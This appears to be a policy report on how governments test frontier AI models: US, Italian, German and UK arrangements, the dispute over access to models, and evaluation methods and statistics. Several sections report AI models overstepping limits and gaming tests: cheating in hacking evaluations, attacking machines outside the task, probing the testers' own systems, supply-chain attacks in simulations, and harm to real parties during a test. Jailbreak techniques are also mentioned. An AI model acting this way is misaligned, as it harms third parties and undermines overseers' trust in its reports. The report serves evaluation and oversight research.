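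The administration announced the programme in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already operating. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), officials promised to patch flaws at a speed and scale "never seen before", but they didn't say how many had been found or fixed. A month later, security specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that they still didn't know how much good it would do. Katie Moussouris, who has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, said the government should record a baseline now, or nobody would ever know whether the programme had helped.

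Gold Eagle receives reports through an existing platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and it does not replace older ways of disclosing flaws. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should keep reporting active attacks through the usual channels. Moussouris doubted that the centre had enough analysts and thought that, without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months.

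She also worried about gathering so many unpatched flaws in one place, where a successful hacker could "hit the bug jackpot". Financial regulators answered questions in Congress on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The flaw database is at Carnegie Mellon, so the breach may not have affected it, but the breach may still make companies more reluctant to trust a programme led by the Treasury.

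Choosing the Treasury made some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Congress had given CISA the job of warning industry about flaws. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA, which had lost people and partnerships under Trump, and rebuild its relationships instead of creating something new. CISA does help run Gold Eagle. But it was not part of the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

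One of the main reasons to put security agencies in charge of testing was that they already had relationships with the operators of power, water and banking systems. The case for doing so is now weaker in the United States, because the administration has neglected the agency that had most of those relationships.

The clearinghouse also depends on a 2015 law, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026, that protects companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats. Without that protection, a bank that finds a serious flaw in its own software would have little reason to report it if a customer could use the report in court. In July a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

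### Italy and Germany

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the country's market surveillance authority under the EU's AI Act, with the power to inspect AI systems and impose penalties. The ACN is also Italy's contact point with EU institutions. The Agency for Digital Italy oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and financial regulators remain responsible for their own sector. The ACN answers to the prime minister, whereas Italy's data protection authority had cited its own independence when it asked for a leading role in 2024.

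The ACN can punish companies, a power missing from the American arrangement. It supervises AI systems in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models they are built on. The Italian law therefore does not put a security agency in charge of testing frontier models. Much of the ACN's new work must wait for the EU's postponed rules on high-risk uses.

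Germany has kept its cyber agency, the BSI, in a more technical role. In its 2025 draft law for applying the AI Act, the digital ministry chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, as the main supervisor, with the BSI contributing cybersecurity expertise. The BSI was already doing this kind of work well before the current models. In 2021 it published criteria that auditors can use to check the security of AI cloud services.

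Both agencies took over work from intelligence services. The BSI grew out of a department of Germany's foreign intelligence service and became a separate civilian body in 1991. Italy moved its national cyber defence work from its intelligence department to the new ACN in 2021. Governments can therefore give a cyber agency a role in AI without involving an agency that also breaks into other countries' networks.

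### Keeping the results secret

The most immediate objection to the American approach is that other testers can't learn from secret results. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a common type of firewall, the UK institute may never hear of it and spend weeks repeating the test. If the NSA has made a mistake, nobody outside will be able to notice. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it.

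Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the framework involves national security and is still changing. The order does allow agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

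Chilson is right about this, because attackers would learn little from knowing who chooses the trusted partners or how long a review takes. Even results can often be published safely. The UK institute, for example, reports that a model has broken into one of its cyber ranges but doesn't explain how the model did it. Secrecy may also lead fewer companies to take part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer, because they don't know enough about what they would be joining.

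The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise in which research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models in their own secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres have an advantage over private testing companies because they don't depend on money from developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department for funding, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong.

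### Testers who also attack

The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so an unpatched flaw can be useful to it. For years it used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling Microsoft. It warned the company only after losing control of the tool, which hackers published in 2017. Criminals and foreign states soon used it too, including in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England that May.

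A new frontier model might find hundreds of such flaws. The NSA could have the model for up to 30 days when almost nobody else does, and would have to choose between reporting the flaws it found and keeping some for its own operations. The order does not forbid using the model to attack. It mentions limits on how the government may use a model during this period, but leaves the details to the framework, which is secret.

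The NSA's defenders can fairly argue that people who break into networks for a living are the best judges of whether a model can do it. They can also point to the formal process in which several US agencies weigh a flaw's value to intelligence against the danger to the public. But the agencies deliberate in private, and the process allows the government to keep some flaws secret. British practice suggests a better approach, because GCHQ has the same two roles but its staff can advise on tests that the institute runs and publishes.

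The other worry about motives is that any administration that helps choose who gets a powerful model first could favour its political friends, and secrecy would make this hard to detect. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian-led body in charge. She argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A civilian agency is no guarantee against political motives, given that the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic, but Congress and journalists can question one more easily than a security agency.

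### What a hacking test misses

The order treats a model as "covered" based only on its cyber capabilities. Even if the NSA did its job well, the order would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus.

This gap may be smaller in practice than it looks. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so the models best at hacking will often be the most capable at biology too. Once the government has access, the order does not limit it to hacking tests, and the US centre already covers biological and chemical weapons in its unclassified work. The gap matters more for a specialised model trained mainly on biological data, which could be dangerous without being able to hack.

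Loss of control overlaps with hacking more than biological risk does. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company had to deal with a cyberattack, regardless of why the models did it. But testers learn little about whether a model would break into a network without being asked from a benchmark that measures whether it can. They need a different experiment, one that gives the model both an opportunity and a reason to break the rules. Cantwell and Rounds asked federal agencies to test more rigorously for this kind of escape.

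The NSA would also not be the obvious agency to lead if the government extended its secret tests to biology. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory reviews of advanced AI. The department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons and study biological threats. If agencies should lead testing because of their secret knowledge, the right agency would depend on the danger being tested, and someone would still have to combine the findings.

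## Whether testing can depend on goodwill

An institute without legal powers needs developers to let it test their models and its government to let it publish the results. In autumn 2026 the UK institute lost access to some new American models for several weeks. The US centre came under closer White House control after members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing some of its reports. How much either institute could do without legal powers depends on the kind of access it has.

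### Depth, timing and length of access

Access to a model can mean anything from an ordinary paid account to a complete copy.

| Depth | What testers get | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model as customers use it | What an ordinary user can make it do, and how well its safeguards hold |
| Safeguards off | The model without its filters, or a version with less safety training | What it could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
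| Reasoning records | The text the model writes while working through a task | Clues to why it did something, and whether it suspected a test |
| Weights | A complete copy of the model | What happens inside it, and how easily retraining removes its safeguards |

Anyone can buy the first kind of access, but the results are easy to misread, because a refusal may only mean that a filter blocked a question the model could have answered. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled the filters that block hazardous biology requests and also supplied a "railfree" variant of the model. This variant beat every model SecureBio had tested before on a task about DNA synthesis screening, which is meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material, and it found a way past some screening systems. The UK's AI Security Institute can get similar access for hacking tests,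 and describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters.

Records matter most when a model does something unexpected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a British capture-the-flag test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. To find out why, investigators had to read the transcripts of the runs.

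Developers have good reason to guard weights most closely, because anyone who steals them has the model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. A copy in a government laboratory would give thieves another target. The European Commission can demand weights, but most tests of what a model can do need only access to the version without safeguards.

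The timing of access matters because problems are easier to fix before launch. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with unreleased configurations and data about its filters. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the researchers' findings led the company to change its defences. Testers could still find the same weaknesses after launch, but attackers could be looking for them by then.

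Testers also need enough time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It ran five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. Ten days may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design a new one if a result looks odd. The 30 days allowed under the American scheme for the most capable hacking models would help testers follow up on such results.

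METR's agreement also let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. A company may have good reasons to want this, such as removing a trade secret or a detail that would help attackers, but readers can't tell what the company changed. Legal protection for an institute's findings could still let developers correct errors and point out secrets, while leaving the final decision to the institute.

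### The dispute over British testing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected American organisations without first giving the model to the UK institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with developers, including Anthropic. Jones (2026) adds in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release.

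On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. An official also told Politico that the US did this with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The security argument makes some sense, since a government would want to patch its own networks before many people had a model that could break into them. It is a weaker reason to exclude a small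 team of testers working for a close ally.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, selected US organisations | Withheld |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |

The evidence for the last two rows is thinner. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked Politico's report to the models launched two days before it, but neither company had confirmed the link by the time of publication. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's outside testers and doesn't mention the UK institute, but the list may be incomplete. The AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. Its list of posts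 has none devoted to the other models in the table, but it doesn't publish on every model it tests.

If the institute did miss Opus 5.5, that may have mattered more than missing Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the newer model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test the company reported, and Anthropic released it far more widely, though with stronger safeguards.

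The institute still had a limited way to test Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the public Claude Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. British testers could have bought access to Fable 5.1 like anyone else, but its filters would have blocked many of the tasks they wanted to try. They also couldn't check Anthropic's own results before launch. The company reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. It cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. The UK institute had found the problem in Mythos 5, so it was an obvious choice to check whether the new model was really better.

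On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher says the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and applied to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies and President Trump's representatives did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By 1 December the UK institute had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so it again had deep access to at least one new OpenAI model.

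The often-quoted 17 days without access is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, because 40 days before the reversal Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Nobody has published the date of the American request.

It is also unclear whether that request fully explains Anthropic's decision. The UK institute tested the earlier Mythos 5 even though the US government had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. During that test, the model affected real people, and Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its security. Anthropic's own caution may have contributed to its decision on Mythos 5.1.

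### What a British law could have changed

Much of the pressure in this dispute seems to have come from the developers' own government, whereas critics of voluntary testing usually worry that developers will stop cooperating when the results become embarrassing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments to "pace the frontier" in the same month. A developer can evidently support government oversight in general and still withhold a model from a foreign government's testers.

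A British law might have strengthened Anthropic's position, because the company could have told the White House that the law required it to give the model to the institute. But the law might also have left Anthropic with contradictory instructions from two governments. In June the US government had used export controls to force the company's models offline, so Anthropic would probably have feared the US government more than the British one. Britain's main threat would be to keep a model off its market. That would have been useless with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering in Britain, but it could have worked with Opus 5.5.

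The EU can make the same threat with a much larger market behind it, so a legal right to test is more useful to some governments than to others. If a smaller country copied the EU's law, developers might launch their models there later, or not at all.

Developers' willingness to cooperate with their own government also has limits. When the Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 in June, Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI also said publicly that the process kept its best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default. Its objection was to limits on who could use the model, not to testing. But if pre-release testing regularly led to such delays, developers might become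 less willing to volunteer for it.

### The US centre and the White House

In May the US centre gained access to more models through voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A spokesperson said the centre's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form.

The public has learned little from this wider access. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of some AI systems. The centre still publishes some work, contrary to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November.

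New results on American models seem to be missing. The UK institute lists two evaluations it carried out with its American counterpart in late 2024, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their joint assessment in July 2026 was of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The US centre's mandate includes comparing American and foreign systems, so it has reason to publish on Chinese ones. But if it published only on those, other countries would find it hard to tell its safety findings from trade promotion, even if every report was accurate.

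The White House has also taken a larger role in running the centre. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, first reported by The Information, to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press described only an informal reporting line to the White House, so the formal move may not have happened.

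Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that someone might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross's role makes this more serious because his office had asked developers to keep new models from the British testers, and under the reported plan he would also oversee senior American testers. If he blocked an American report on a model that the British testers could not access, no government body in either country could tell the public what was wrong with the model.

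Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a reasonable hope for such a small body. The June executive order on frontier models did not mention the centre, and independence is not much use if nobody asks for its advice. Its officials could also do more about a dangerous model if they reported it directly to the people who decide on export controls.

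Both sides could be right if the centre gains influence in private while publishing less. The benefits had yet to appear in early November, when the centre still had the same budget and no permanent director. A larger budget would support the optimists, and the critics' view would be harder to believe if the centre published a report that embarrassed a major American developer.

An institute can work close to the head of government and still publish embarrassing findings. The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and on 4 August it published a report on the Mythos 5 incident. The incident was embarrassing for Anthropic and also for the institute, because it had happened in one of the institute's own tests. But no statute guarantees that the institute can publish such a report next time.

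### Proposals for a statutory footing

A law could make an institute permanent, give it a right to test, or protect its right to publish, and it could do any one of these without the others. Jay Obernolte's bill to put the US centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop an official from holding back a report. The civilian-led body in the FRONTIER Act deals with part of the worry about secrecy. The mandatory reviews in Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would do the most to end the reliance on goodwill, although the Energy Department would run them rather than the centre.

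In September 2026, a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had since indicated that international principles should come first. That could mean a long wait for a bill, since President Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves.

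The other British proposals don't fill the gap. Narayan's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related breaches, but that duty falls on the victims of attacks, not on AI companies. Jones describes a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. The monitoring might give officials a reason to inspect models. But the most advanced models come from American companies, and a British ban would not give the institute access to their laboratories.

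Ministers may also fear that a law would lose them the access they have just regained. The institute now gets models early because American developers and the White House allow it, and both might see such a law as hostile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could rely less on early access, for example by helping to build up Britain's AI testing industry and by researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. This work would be useful, but it would not warn the government about a dangerous model before its release.

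A modest law could avoid some of these problems by letting the institute test any frontier model on sale in Britain, with the safeguards off and for a fixed minimum period. The law could also let it publish the results after removing details that would help attackers. Access before a model went on sale would remain voluntary, so developers could keep sharing unfinished models without treating every conversation as a legal matter. The institute would still depend on goodwill for early warnings, but a developer that stopped cooperating could no longer avoid a proper test once its model was on sale.

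### The evidence that would settle it

The UK institute has tested more than 30 models, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many others it asked for and didn't get. A useful public record would list every request, the date of the answer, the depth of access and the number of days the testers had. It would also show whether a developer or a government caused each refusal or delay. If governments caused most of them, a duty on developers would be the wrong remedy, or at least an incomplete one.

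The European Commission and the US centre could keep the same record. Supporters of voluntary testing would expect the UK institute to get models earlier than the Commission and learn more from developers' engineers, while supporters of legal powers would expect the Commission to reach companies that refuse voluntary testing. The comparison is not yet possible because the Commission has not announced a test of any frontier model.

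A record of access would still not show findings that officials suppressed. Each institute could therefore publish the date it finished each evaluation, even when the results had to stay secret for a while. If the US centre finished ten evaluations of American models and published none of them within a year, Congress would know which evaluations to request.

Testing the models that the UK institute missed in September could also give some evidence of whether its absence mattered. If the institute now examines Opus 5.5 with the safeguards off and finds a serious weakness that METR and the other outside testers overlooked, the harm done by the dispute will be clear. If it finds nothing new, the case for giving it a legal right to test will be somewhat weaker, though one reassuring result would be weak evidence about the next model.

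## What the tests show and whether they change anything

Access to a model matters only if the tests reveal something people would otherwise miss and someone acts on it. Published tests of hacking ability clearly show large differences between models, but they are a poorer guide to what a model could do to a real company. Their effect on what developers release is even harder to trace.

### How testers build an evaluation

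An evaluation starts from a threat, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network and steal its files. Testers can't try this on a real company, so they need a simulation with a clear end point. The UK institute built a network of about 20 computers for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the details.

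A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which makes it an agent. They also decide whether it can access the internet and how many tokens it can use. The limit for each run at The Last Ones is 100 million tokens.

Models respond differently each time, so one run proves little. AISI gives a model ten runs at The Last Ones, a cyber range, and five attempts at each of its shorter tasks. Short tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the hidden piece of data or doesn't. On the range, testers count the steps completed, so a model that gets halfway scores higher than one that fails at the start. Plans and explanations are harder to score because testers need experts or another AI model to grade them, and someone has to check that grading.

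A score of 17 steps is hard for a minister to interpret, so testers also compare models with people. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It sorts its 70 short tasks by the experience they require: 18 suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level tasks half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These comparisons are loose because the 20 hours is an estimate and, with only eight expert tasks, solving one more raises the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

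### Inspect

In April 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its software framework for running evaluations, as open source. A tester supplies the tasks, the way the model should work on them and the rule for scoring. Inspect then runs the model and records what it does. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents from other computers, and Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse records of past runs.

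Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. The US centre, then called CAISI, used Inspect's standard agent in April 2026 to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

A shared tool makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, but the scores may still differ. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' because the instructions, the software around the model and the token budget differ. Everyone who uses a shared tool also gets any bugs it contains.

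### Tests with novices and tests of safeguards

Tests for biological weapons risks need a different design, because much of the danger depends on what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Suppose testers recruit 40 people with no laboratory training and give them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. If eight of the 20 with the model succeed and four of the 20 without it do, the model seems to double a novice's chances. But with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 48. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to a rise of about 11 to 29 points.

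Such trials are slow, and the developer may have replaced the model before they end. Paid volunteers also differ from a determined attacker who might practise for a year. The methods are unsettled, and the US centre's guide to measuring this kind of uplift is still a draft.

Some biology tests don't need volunteers, such as the UK institute's October 2026 test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If agents can do this, restricting who may download such tools protects the public less than it seems to.

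A safeguard test leaves the filters on and measures how much work it takes to get past them. Testers can record how long an expert needs and whether the method works on more than one question. A universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, is especially serious because whoever finds it can pass it on. In February 2026 the UK institute described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

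Open models are easier to misuse, since anyone who has the weights can remove many of the safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK institute found that this worked for open models of proteins without much effect on their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

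The institute often combines several kinds of test. Its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered short tasks, a cyber range and safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's long simulated attacks, which suggested the recent jump in hacking ability was not limited to Anthropic's models.

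### What ten attempts can show

If a model breaks into a simulated network in three of ten attempts, its true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed over thousands of tries, could be well above or below 30%. If the true rate were below about 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result fits both a model that rarely succeeds and one that usually does.

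Ten failures also leave a lot of doubt about the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10, which drops to 5% when p is about 26%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. Even a 20% rate would be useful to an attacker who can try again every night. To bring the limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row. AISI estimates that a full-length run of Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs roughly $85, so 300 runs would cost about $25,000 for one model on one range.

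In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, NIST reports that the Chinese model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If two models were equally good, a gap as wide as one against seven would arise by chance in about 2% of comparisons, and one against six in about 6%. Ten attempts are enough to suggest that Kimi K3 is worse than those two models, but not to show which of the two is better.

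The other results are much stronger evidence that Kimi K3 trails the leading models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

These calculations deal only with chance, and they assume that the attempts are independent. They can't show whether the range resembles a real network.

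### Zero Energy

The UK institute expected Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, to stay difficult for longer than it did. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it.

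| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. The two Astra models also went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

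The result is weaker evidence about real networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a real company would have caught the model. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if they had already gained a foothold.

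Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that these models can take over a well-defended network once they have a foothold inside it, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The next version of the range will test that separately. The mistake matters less for comparing the three models, since they presumably all had the same head start. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than this range could show.

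The institute has been better at describing what new models can do than at predicting it. One of its measures is how long a hacking task models can complete 80% of the time, counted in hours of human expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by less than three and the second by almost six. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A company that had planned its defences around the November estimate would have been badly unprepared.

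### How far open models are behind

AISI also used its tests to estimate how long it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the ranges it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

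Developers can monitor a closed model's users and cut them off, but nobody can recall an open model once it is released. The gap between closed and open models is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a new hacking ability first appears. If the gap held for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, an open model with similar abilities would have arrived between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. It may also have slightly overstated the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

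Price could matter as much as the gap. At advertised prices, a full-length run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19, so an attacker could afford about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. A model with a 3% chance of success per run would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 independent runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro may not have even a 3% chance at The Last Ones, because it got less far than an older and weaker Claude model. Against an easier target, though, DeepSeek V4 Pro may be more worrying than Opus 4.6.

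### All five models tried to cheat

In July 2026 the UK institute reported that all five models it had examined for cheating tried to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked computers that weren't part of the test.

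*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of their 475 runs each, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. An automated monitor flagged suspicious actions in the records but may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as minimums. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which led the institute to think that training methods matter as well as ability.

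Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a capability score, and to the best of their knowledge they have not missed any cheating. They can't rule it out, and the checking takes time. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI built a tool to search its own past records for the same problem.

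Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The testers couldn't include two of the OpenAI models in this part of the analysis because they lacked full access to those models' reasoning.

In one case, the institute had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. No information leaked, but a company that gave the same model an impossible job might have weaker defences than the institute.

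The institute also tests for this kind of behaviour. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. That comparison is more useful than the percentage, which depends on how the testers designed the simulations and is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in real use.

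### American tests of Chinese models

The US centre's best-known results are about Chinese models, and critics have questioned the tests and how officials present them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first large assessment, from September 2025, in which the centre found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration had ordered the comparison, and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

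Tom's Hardware cautioned that other benchmarks might give different results. Eric Hartford objected in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. This is a fair response to anyone who cites the report as proof of spying. But the centre found that the DeepSeek models were easier to hijack, which is a good reason for a bank not to build on them, whatever DeepSeek intended.

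CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 dealt with some of the doubts about method. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. It chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two were not public, so DeepSeek would have found it hard to train for those two. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

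CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

CAISI then scored the models' ability on a scale where every 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about a quarter of the time.

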